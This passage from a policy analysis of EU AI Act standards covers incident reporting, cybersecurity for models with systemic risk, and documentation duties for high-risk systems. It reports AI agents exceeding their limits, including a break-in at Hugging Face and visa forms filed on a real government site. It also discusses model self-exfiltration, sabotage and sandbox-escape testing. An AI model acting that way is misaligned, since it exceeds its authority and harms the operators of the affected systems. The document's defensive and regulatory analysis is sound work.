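Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, when discussing the wiki, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when it had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face case but not the wiki or RubyGems cases. The spokesman may therefore have meant the July notification. Euractiv's account is more convincing because it treats the cases separately and says that a spokesman confirmed there was no formal report on RubyGems.

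Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may interpret "serious" narrowly. That reading would be defensible in both cases if the agents caused no lasting harm, because neither the Act nor the Code requires a report on a near miss by itself. The Code's signatories include data on near misses only as background to a serious incident. A report about the wiki or RubyGems case before the break-in at Hugging Face could have warned the AI Office that OpenAI's agents were exceeding their limits, but only if OpenAI had known about the case in time.

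Anthropic reported a comparable case to the US government. A model that was supposed to practice on a copy of a form found the real one on a State Department website, and Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, as Hoefer reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

### What a standard could fix first

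The first task would be to write a taxonomy of incidents, with examples of each type. It could have separate categories for stolen models, escapes from test environments, unauthorized access to outside systems, and cases where a model helps a criminal carry out an attack. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which could plausibly do so. Its definition of an incident covers the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" and breaches of any applicable law. That definition would therefore fit incidents that occur in tests or involve groups of agents, as well as the Australian case, better than the one in Article 3(49).

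A severity scale would help companies and the AI Office agree on what "serious" means. Nuclear regulators rate events from 0 to 7 on an international scale that separates minor anomalies from major accidents. A scale for AI models could reflect how many people an event affected, whether the harm is reversible, and how far the model exceeded its authority. The wiki edits would probably rank low and the Hugging Face break-in higher. Companies would still dispute ratings, but they would have to explain them using common criteria.

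The data format is the least controversial part. The European Commission has published a template for incidents involving models with systemic risk, and its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers another for high-risk systems. The Commission also seeks alignment with the OECD's common reporting framework, which lists 29 criteria for describing an incident. A standard could combine these into a machine-readable form with space for several models and providers. It could also give each event a shared number so that authorities could connect reports from the cloud company, the hospital and the model provider.

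*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that incident reports produce useful signals only if they are compatible across borders. Compatible reports can reveal where a company's earlier evaluations fell short. In the United States, the White House's task force on advanced AI said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the process. If the EU and the US agreed soon on the main fields of a report, companies would not have to describe each incident in two ways.

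A standard should also specify when the reporting period begins. Under the Code, it begins when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, but a suspected causal link is enough to count as involvement. A company that suspects its model might therefore claim it is not yet "aware". European data protection authorities treat an organization as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. A standard for models could start the period earlier, when any employee responsible for safety or security has reasonable grounds to suspect the model. It could also require companies to review the records of their agents and test runs at fixed intervals, so that they could not delay the start of the period by failing to look.

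Incident reporting is arguably the easiest of the Article 55 duties to standardize. A committee could borrow from reporting rules in data protection, cybersecurity and aviation, and it would not need to agree on how to predict rare harm or how much risk is acceptable. An inspector could check whether a provider met a deadline by comparing two dates. The hardest part would be root cause analysis, because even a provider with complete records may not be able to explain why its model behaved as it did. A standard could require the provider to preserve those records and test whether the behavior recurs.

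A standard cannot expand the legal duty to report serious incidents. If it included a requirement to report every near miss, companies could ignore that requirement and still meet Article 55(1)(c), because Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to actual harm. Legislators would have to amend that definition to make near-miss reports mandatory. Until then, a standard could include a shorter form for voluntary near-miss reports.

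## Standardizing cybersecurity for models with systemic risk

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies across industries have protected data and buildings for decades, and auditors routinely certify them against published standards. A committee writing a standard for this duty would therefore have far more to build on than one writing a standard on systemic risk. It would mainly struggle to decide how strong an attacker the protection must withstand.

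### What the duty protects

The most valuable asset is the model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) explains how much an attacker gains by copying them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a stolen copy would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief could also remove the model's safety training and avoid the provider's filters and monitoring.

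Weights can leak without hacking. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites LLaMA, which Meta had shared with researchers before someone posted it online in 2023, and a Mistral AI model that leaked through a customer's employee in early 2024.

Recital 115 of the Act describes the duty broadly, covering accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures as well as theft. It suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets along with the weights. Some attackers may want to damage a model, for instance by planting training data that makes it misbehave in certain situations. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warned that covert sabotage could be very hard to detect and might slow a developer only gradually. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working to defend US developers against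 nation-states.

Thiergart also argues that companies must treat advanced models as a new type of insider threat. A model that can reach both its own weights and the internet might copy itself to an outside computer, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

A model's ability to attack other people's systems poses the systemic risk of cyber offence, which falls under Article 55(1)(b), not Article 55(1)(d). A company could guard a dangerous hacking model perfectly from theft and still sell access to criminals. The two duties are connected, however, because theft does more harm if the stolen model is good at hacking.

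### Commitment 6 and its appendix

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces Commitment 6 of the Code. Signatories commit to protecting a model throughout its life, so that the risks from theft and unauthorized access or release remain acceptable. Each signatory first defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand. These attackers must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors".

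The Code doesn't name states, but a signatory that expects a state to target it has to include that state in its security goal. The Code leaves the signatory to judge whether a state will target it, though the provider of one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that no intelligence service is interested in it.

Appendix 4, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, lists the measures:

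| Part of the appendix | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, regular software updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every device that holds them, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Access to weights in use | Authorization for each person and program, checked at least every six months; limits on the rate of output |
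| Insiders, including models | Background checks, staff training, sandboxes (isolated environments) for models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Attacks by a red team, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, intrusion detection, a security team that responds to alerts |

Limiting how fast data can leave a system is effective because the weights of leading models take up terabytes. An intruder can copy two terabytes in about 33 minutes through an interface that allows one gigabyte per second, but needs 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

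Most of the measures protect secrecy, and only the check of training data deals specifically with tampering. Some apply only "as appropriate", and a signatory may introduce the measures in stages as its model becomes more capable.

Each measure in the appendix has a stated objective. A signatory may replace a measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its Model Report. For example, the Code calls for keeping encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in a computer. A company might instead use a separate device built to store keys, and would have to show that intruders still can't read the weights. This flexibility keeps the Code from tying companies to aging technology. It also makes the AI Office's work harder, because judging whether an alternative is as good takes more expertise than confirming that a chip is present.

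### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
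| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To develop the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker, though most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the scores as rough averages. RAND then recommended a preliminary set of measures for each level.

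RAND's security levels cover less than Article 55(1)(d) does. RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and left out tampering, outages and the misuse of ordinary access. A company at SL4 could still have a serious weakness in how it checks its training data.

### From SL3 to a goal that companies set

The Code's drafts relied on these levels. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed protection in line with SL3 against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders. It encouraged only signatories that expected states to try to steal the weights to aim for SL4 or above. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* called for "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and added AI systems to the possible insiders. METR included the same minimum in a template framework for developers.

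Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act*, asked why the commitment covered only non-state attackers. She also wanted the chairs to delete the reference to AI systems as insiders, because she objects to treating AI as a responsible actor. The chairs kept the idea, and the final appendix covers exfiltration and sabotage by models. This seems right, since planning for a program to leave its sandbox doesn't shift responsibility from the company to the program.

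The final Code sets no minimum security level and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their measures with in the Model Report. Under the third draft, an official could have checked whether a company had reached SL3, but now has to judge whether the company met its own goal and whether that goal was reasonable. The chairs may have had good reasons for the change, because the benchmarks were preliminary and RAND, a private American organization, controls them.

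The chairs weakened the text in two other ways. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party, but the final Code calls for outside validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". The drafts also protected unreleased "associated assets", such as algorithmic insights and, in the third draft, training data and code. The final commitment covers models and their infrastructure, and the detailed measures concern the weights.

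Algorithmic insights are the methods that make a model better or cheaper to train. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate levels for them and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A spy can't memorize terabytes of weights, but might learn a valuable method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Because Recital 115 refers to algorithms, a standard that covered only weights would leave out something the legislators had in mind.

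### The evidence on companies' security

There is little public evidence of which level any company has reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some were far behind. She presented this as her own assessment, and no company had stated it publicly. Her estimate is informed, but it is well over a year old and nobody outside the companies can check it.

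Companies publish more about their security targets than about their results. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended controls in line with SL2 for a model that crossed the framework's first threshold for help with biological weapons. This was one level below the minimum in the Code's third draft.

Anthropic applied its own ASL-3 security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. ASL-3 did not aim to protect against state programs or sophisticated insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the two levels are not equivalent.

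The AI Office can learn more about providers' security than the public can. A signatory must describe in its Model Report its Security Goal, its security measures and how those measures meet the goal. The Commission's information requests of August 2026 also covered security.

### Existing standards and their gaps

The second draft referred signatories to several security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST 800-53, a US catalogue of controls. The final commitment names none of them. A European committee could choose from the following candidates.

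**ISO/IEC 27001** is the best-known standard for managing information security. A company identifies its own risks, selects controls for them and compares its selection with the standard's list of 93 controls. An outside certifier then checks the system. Many AI companies already know this procedure, but the standard doesn't specify how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop. The company also defines the scope of the certificate, so it could certify its offices and leave out the data center where it trains models.

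**ETSI EN 304 223**, published in January 2026, is a security baseline for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover stages from design to the disposal of data and models. For instance, developers should limit how fast outsiders can query a model, and give an AI system only the permissions it needs. The standard is more relevant to securing AI models than ISO/IEC 27001, but a baseline for all AI is too low for models that states and criminal syndicates target. It is a European standard but not a harmonized one under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

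**prEN 18282** is JTC 21's cybersecurity specification for high-risk systems. The committee redrafted it in late 2025 and submitted it to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German body DIN, gives 15 July as the end of the comment period in Germany. The committee must address the comments before CEN and CENELEC can publish a final standard.

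The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers five groups of threats:

- data poisoning, which manipulates the data that a model learns from
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial inputs that cause a system to make mistakes
- confidentiality attacks, including reconstructing a model from its answers
- flaws in the model

For each group, the draft sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also has a chapter on testing, with acceptance criteria.

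These parts would be useful for general-purpose models, but the draft expressly excludes conventional cybersecurity. The confidentiality attacks it covers exploit a system's outputs or interfaces. Protecting a server from an intruder who wants to copy the model's weights is ordinary IT security, which the draft leaves to other standards. The draft is also written to counter "malicious third parties", which does not describe a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. Only about a page of the draft covers threats specific to generative models.

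| Threat | ISO/IEC 27001 | ETSI EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | The Code's appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies the weights from a server | Yes, if the company includes the server | In general terms | No | Yes |
| Attacker reconstructs the model from its outputs | Only if the company identifies the risk | In general terms | Yes | Partly, through output limits |
| Employee steals the weights | Yes, if in scope | Partly | Little | Yes |
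| Attacker poisons the training data | Only if the company identifies the risk | In general terms | Yes, with tests | One measure |
| Model copies itself out | No specific control | Partly, through limited permissions | No | Yes, through sandboxes |

Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act will cover secure design and vulnerability handling for software and devices on the EU market. They are better suited to programs that customers install than to models that run on the provider's own computers. They also don't cover how to secure the data center where a company trains an unreleased model.

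**EU certification schemes** have a similar limit. EUCC, the scheme for products, certifies items such as security chips. It could confirm that the device holding the encryption keys is secure, but not that the company uses it properly. A scheme for cloud services would fit data centers better, but member states have argued for years over whether it should require protection from foreign governments.

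Under EU law, a high-risk AI system can be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements or holds a certificate from a recognized scheme. The rules for this presumption don't mention Article 55(1)(d), so a model provider with the same certificate still has to argue that its protection is adequate.

A standard for models would therefore have to combine several texts. The company-wide controls could come from ISO/IEC 27001, with a fixed scope that includes every place the weights are kept. The defenses against poisoning could come from prEN 18282, and the Code's appendix would supply the measures to protect the weights and guard against self-exfiltration.

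### How much an auditor can check

One reason to start with security is that auditors can check much of it directly. They can scan a company's storage for copies of the weights and compare the results with the register. They can also search the logs for anyone who isn't on the list of people with direct access. The second draft proposed a measurable target: 100% of the defined access points to the weights would have the specified controls. The chairs later dropped all such indicators, but a standard could restore this one. Encrypting weights also doesn't depend on unsettled science, unlike estimating the risk of an epidemic.

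Confirming that a control exists does not show that it works. An auditor who had only confirmed that OpenAI isolated its tests would have found nothing wrong before the break-in at Hugging Face. A standard should therefore require attempts to defeat the main controls. For sandboxes, the provider could instruct its most capable model to escape, and then report whether the model succeeded.

Tests of this kind can check security up to about SL3. A company can hire ten experienced attackers for several months, and their failure would be reasonable evidence that its defenses would hold against a criminal syndicate. But it can't hire 1,000 experts for several years, and a small red team's failure is little evidence that the defenses would hold against a determined state with secret techniques and agents among the staff.

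*Securing AI Model Weights* only outlined its top security level, SL5, and others are now working out the details. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision from May 2026, sets out requirements for AI data centers. It defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, but auditors cannot measure plausibility. Thiergart expects SL5 to require cooperation between companies and governments, though a European standard could not oblige a foreign government to take part. Thiergart also considers it an open question whether a company could still serve customers at that level. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach SL5.

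Defenses against criminals and most insiders are at least as ready for a standard as incident reporting is. The standard could set a tested minimum near SL3. Beyond that minimum, a company that expects attacks from states would have to explain its defenses to the AI Office case by case. But if the presumption of conformity covered all of Article 55(1)(d), a company that met the minimum could argue that it didn't have to do anything more. The annex that matches the standard to the Act would have to make clear that the presumption doesn't extend to attacks by states.

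Another objection is that a detailed public standard would help attackers. The chairs took this seriously in the second draft, which limited what companies should publish about their own security. The risk is smaller for a standard, because a well-designed defense doesn't depend on keeping its general method secret. For example, an attacker who learns that every provider must encrypt its weights still needs the key to read them. The standard could state the requirements and leave network plans, alarm thresholds and red-team results in confidential files for the AI Office.

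### Open-weight models

Commitment 6 ends when the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. RAND similarly argues that protecting particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. But Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception. Read literally, it still requires the provider to ensure adequate protection for a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

"Adequate" is best read as requiring different protections before and after the weights are published. Before publication, the provider has to keep the weights secret, because a leak would release the model before the provider had finished assessing its risks. After publication, secrecy is pointless, but someone could still plant hidden behavior in a copy and offer it as the original. The provider could sign the official files cryptographically so that users can detect changes. The Code doesn't require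 this, but a standard could easily add it.

The Code also exempts a closed model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights are public, but it doesn't specify how to compare capabilities. Suppose a closed model scores 55 on a general benchmark and 40 on a hacking test, while the best open model scores 60 and 20. The closed model is weaker overall but would be more useful to a criminal. A standard should require a separate comparison for each systemic risk, as the Code already does for judging whether one model is as safe as another.

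Even with this correction, a new open model could immediately end the commitment for many older closed models. Ending it is reasonable for the older models' weights, but the servers that store them may also hold training methods that the provider still uses in its newest models. Whether a provider may publish weights depends on its risk assessment, because no security measure can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

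## Model documentation and the standards for high-risk AI systems

A company that builds a high-risk AI system on another firm's model has to prove certain things about that model. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the model's provider to give the company some of the information it needs to do this, but not all of it. The largest gap is in information about training data.

### What model providers must disclose

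Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum documentation that model providers must prepare for the AI Office and national authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum for downstream providers. Both cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters, license, and input and output formats. Annex XII adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with outside software and how much input it accepts at once. Annex XI adds the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the computation used for training, and the energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing to the authorities.

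Both annexes require the provider to describe the type and origin of the data and how the provider cleaned and filtered it. Annex XI also requires the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the provider selected them, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes and marks the recipients of each item.

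| Item | Downstream providers | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, means of integration | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | At least two significant figures |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Amount, scope and selection of the data | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect bias in the data | No | Yes |
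| Training methods and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computation and energy use | No | Yes |

Downstream providers can also request information beyond what the form gives them if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to meet their own duties. The Code gives model providers 14 days to answer these requests, barring exceptional circumstances, while the AI Office sets a deadline in each of its own requests. Mondaq instead describes the time limit as "generally 14 days" for both kinds of request.

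National authorities receive their documentation items through the AI Office, in particular when they need to check a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model. An official inspecting a recruitment tool could therefore learn how the model's developer looked for bias, even if the company selling the tool has never seen this information.

### What system providers must prove

The requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits these articles into 87 separate requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI classified. Most of the requirements concern the company's procedures and documents, and only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete data. A company can write its own procedures whatever model it uses, so it depends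 on its supplier mainly for the requirements that address AI-specific risk sources.

Under Article 10, the data used for training, validation and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and protection against attacks such as data poisoning. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires a risk management cycle, which would partly carry over to models.

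Providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare technical documentation for the authorities. Under Annex IV, this includes, "where relevant", the scope and main characteristics of the training data and how the provider obtained and selected the data. The Model Documentation Form reserves these same items for authorities.

It is debatable whether Article 10 covers the data behind a model that the system provider bought. The article applies in full to systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and for other systems only the testing data must meet its criteria. A language model is the product of training, so a literal reading includes the billions of web pages its developer collected. No one could show that those pages are representative for hiring accountants, because the developer did not collect them for that purpose. A narrower reading, covering only the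 data that the system provider itself used, is more workable but would let a provider avoid the examination for bias by buying a model instead of training one. A standard on datasets could settle much of this in practice by specifying what a provider must check when it uses someone else's model.

### The quality management standard, EN 18286

EN 18286, the first standard under the Act, covers quality management, meaning how a company organizes its work so that its systems meet the law. It does not address training data in that detail. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, about three years after the Commission's request. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the formal adoption to 12 July and the standard's entry into force as a harmonized standard to 14 October, after the Commission cited it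 in the Official Journal. A provider that meets EN 18286 can now claim a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

The presumption of conformity that EN 18286 offers for Article 17 does not extend to data, accuracy or cybersecurity, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a biased product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard is "primarily intended" for organizations that provide high-risk systems. A model provider may adopt it, but would gain no presumption of conformity with its duties under Article 53.

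The draft that went out for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), set out the main procedures, though the committee could still change details afterwards:

- **Compliance strategy:** for each legal requirement, the provider chooses a cited standard, a common specification, another standard or its own solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must produce objective evidence that it meets the requirement.
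- **Testing:** the provider sets acceptance limits in its test plans, as numbers or in another verifiable form, and completes validation before release.
- **Suppliers:** the provider sets criteria for choosing suppliers, monitors them and re-evaluates them. It remains responsible for work it outsources.
- **Changes:** the provider reviews the consequences of both planned and unintended changes to a system.
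- **Traceability:** the provider can link each version of a system to its documentation, and ideally to the specific model and datasets.

The draft required ("shall") providers to make sure that supplied components conform to the law, but only recommended ("should") that they tell suppliers what they need, such as disclosure of vulnerabilities. It also envisaged checks at the supplier's premises. A manufacturer can inspect the factory that makes its circuit boards, but a small software company that accesses a model over the internet has no comparable way to inspect its supplier. The supply-chain clause did not list what a company needs to know about a model.

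### The other drafts

The standards for the technical requirements are less advanced. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, described their state in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). At the enquiry stage, national standards bodies collect public comments on a draft.

| Subject | State in December 2025 | Known later step |
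|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | More than 400 requests for reconsideration under review | None |
| Quality of datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 | None |
| Bias | Working draft expected by early 2026 | None |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 | Enquiry in 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 | None |
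| Evaluation of language systems (ISO 23282) | Committee draft open for comment | None |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Full redraft after criticism from the Commission | Enquiry from May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft expected that month, enquiry by February 2026 | None |

The later step for prEN 18229-1 comes from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the enquiry text itself.

The drafts on datasets and bias, which matter most to a company using another firm's model, were the furthest behind, and ETUC reported that the datasets draft needed more contributors. CEN and CENELEC had already taken exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the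 Development of Standards* explains that comments from the enquiry would then be held over for the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing at once. The first versions will therefore probably have known faults, but the next versions offer an early opportunity to add rules on supplied models.

### Example: a hiring tool on another firm's model

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a tool that scores and ranks job applications by sending each one to a bigger firm's large language model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole. The company therefore could not escape the rules by having one program summarize applications and another rank the summaries.

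The next table shows what the company can use for each requirement. "Arrives" means that downstream providers get the item through the Model Documentation Form.

| Requirement | What arrives | What the company can test or do alone | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Intended tasks, acceptable uses | Foreseeable misuse of its own tool | Known failure modes, the supplier's evaluation results |
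| Data (Art. 10) | Type, origin and curation | Its own training and test data; unequal outcomes | Scope and selection of the model's data, measures to detect bias |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Architecture, size range, means of integration | A description of its own design | Training methods and the reasons for design choices |
| Logs (Art. 12) | Model name, input and output formats | A record of each request and answer | Warning of changes behind the same name |
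| Instructions and human oversight (Arts. 13 and 14) | General uses and limits on input | Whether recruiters notice wrong scores | A reliable account of why the model gave a score |
| Accuracy (Art. 15) | No figures | Agreement with experienced recruiters on sample applications | Whether the model saw the test material in training |
| Robustness (Art. 15) | Maximum input size | Reworded applications, unusual layouts, other languages | Results for the next version of the model |
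| Cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Required software and hardware | Applications with hidden instructions to the model | Checks for poisoned training data |

Some suppliers publish evaluation results voluntarily, and every model provider must publish a summary of its training content. The AI Office's template for the summary includes a list of the most heavily used web domains. The hiring company can therefore learn roughly where the data came from, but not whether the supplier checked how the data portrays women engineers or older applicants.

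The company can look for the effects of such bias without the supplier's help or access to the model's training data. Suppose it submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool recommends 300 of the men's versions for interview and 270 of the women's. In 240 cases it recommends both versions, in 60 only the man's and in 30 only the woman's. If the name made no difference, the 90 cases with different results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 30 would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand such tests. The company has therefore found a bias of three percentage points.

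A test like this finds only what the tester thinks to vary. Changing names does not show how the tool treats career breaks, which are more common among women, or a degree from a university abroad. The company would need further tests for age, disability, ethnicity and combinations of these, in every language in which it sells the tool. If the supplier updates the model, the company has to repeat the tests. Information about the supplier's own checks would help the company decide what to test first.

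Descriptions of training data are largely of little use to the hiring company. It learns almost nothing about the ranking of accountants from a statement that the supplier filtered offensive web pages. This suggests that the company needs the supplier's test results and advance notice of changes more than a fuller description of the data. The supplier has also been able to produce such results more easily since July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council extended to providers of AI models the legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The processing must be strictly necessary and follow the same safeguards as for high-risk systems.

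### Written agreements under Article 25

The hiring company can seek the missing information through a contract. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added AI models by name to the list of supplies, which removed any doubt that the paragraph covers them.

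Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the agreement requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A developer that owes downstream providers no documentation under the open-source exception in Article 53 may therefore still need an agreement with every company that uses its model in a high-risk system. It can hardly negotiate with thousands of people who download the model. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

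Article 25(4) also does not specify what happens if a supplier refuses to agree to useful terms. A company with 40 employees has little bargaining power against a leading model developer, and its practical remedy is to choose another model. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms for these agreements, which would at least spare small companies from drafting their own.

A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build. Under Article 25(1), this happens if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a staffing agency that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank job candidates takes on all the duties of a provider.

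Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's original provider must then cooperate by supplying sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that the law now also specifies fines for breaching this duty. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do in a single sentence in the terms of use.

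Article 25(4) has no such exception, so the hiring company has a better claim to assistance with its model than the agency has with its chatbot. A model provider could still prohibit the use of its model for recruitment in its acceptable use policy. The hiring company would then be breaking its contract by using the model, and could hardly expect the provider's help.

### Modified models and integrated firms

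The hiring company might also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good and bad applications. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company would become a model provider only if fine-tuning took more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would have taken about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training three times on 20,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/80,000 of the threshold.

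If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which is one-third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. The company's fine-tuning would still use less than a thousandth of that. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the supplier responsible for the model under Article 53, but it gives the hiring company more to prove because Article 10 clearly applies to the 20,000 applications. If past recruiters favored men, the model may learn to do the same.

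Even above the threshold, the company would have to document only its modification, including any new training data, not the information its supplier had withheld.

These gaps do not exist if one firm makes both the model and the hiring tool. The firm must meet the obligations for both models and high-risk systems, but its staff can use the complete documentation for both. The draft of EN 18286 also covered components that the provider made itself, so the firm would still have to check its own model as a supplied component.

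Supervision is also simpler for a firm that makes both the model and the system. The AI Office generally has exclusive power over such systems, and since July 2026 this includes cases where two companies in the same group made the model and the system. The European Parliament and Council left some cases with national authorities, particularly where a sector has its own supervisor. An integrated firm can thus give one authority a complete file, while its smaller competitor has to rely on outside tests and a supplier that may sell a rival tool. The Act's division of information gives large model developers an advantage in high-risk markets that is unrelated to the quality of their products.

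### Ways to close the gap

A shared documentation format would be the easiest improvement. The model provider could label each item with the high-risk requirement it supports, and the hiring company could copy it into its own file. Both sides would save time, but the format would not require suppliers to fill in the fields. To cover the bias item, the Form or Annex XII would have to change. The Commission can amend the annex by a delegated act, which would also bind companies that refused to sign the Code. However, the Act allows this "in light of evolving technological developments", and a supplier could argue that a gap in the original list is not a technological development.

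JTC 21 could instead put supplier clauses into the high-risk standards. The drafts on datasets and bias could list what a company must try to obtain from its model supplier, and which tests it must run if the supplier refuses. These tests would help small companies most, because they could still comply without the supplier's cooperation. However, these standards apply to the buyer, so if they required information that no supplier gives, they would only keep small companies out of high-risk markets.

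A standard for Article 53(1)(b), written to match the high-risk standards, would apply directly to the supplier, which would gain a presumption of conformity by following it. It could require the supplier to give every version a fixed identifier, announce changes in advance, and disclose known failure modes and results from common bias tests in the main European languages. The hiring company could then use those results as a starting point for its own tests. The standard would have to use the same terms and measures as the drafts on accuracy and bias, so writing it before those drafts are stable would be risky.

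Model providers can object that these remedies would expose trade secrets. Article 53(1)(b) expressly protects such secrets, as does Article 25(5) for the duty to cooperate with a new provider. Recital 88 extends the protection to the written agreements of Article 25(4), which Article 25(5) does not mention. The concern is reasonable for the selection and mixture of training data, which can give a developer a real lead over competitors. A popular model may have thousands of downstream providers, and a leak from any one of them would expose this information.

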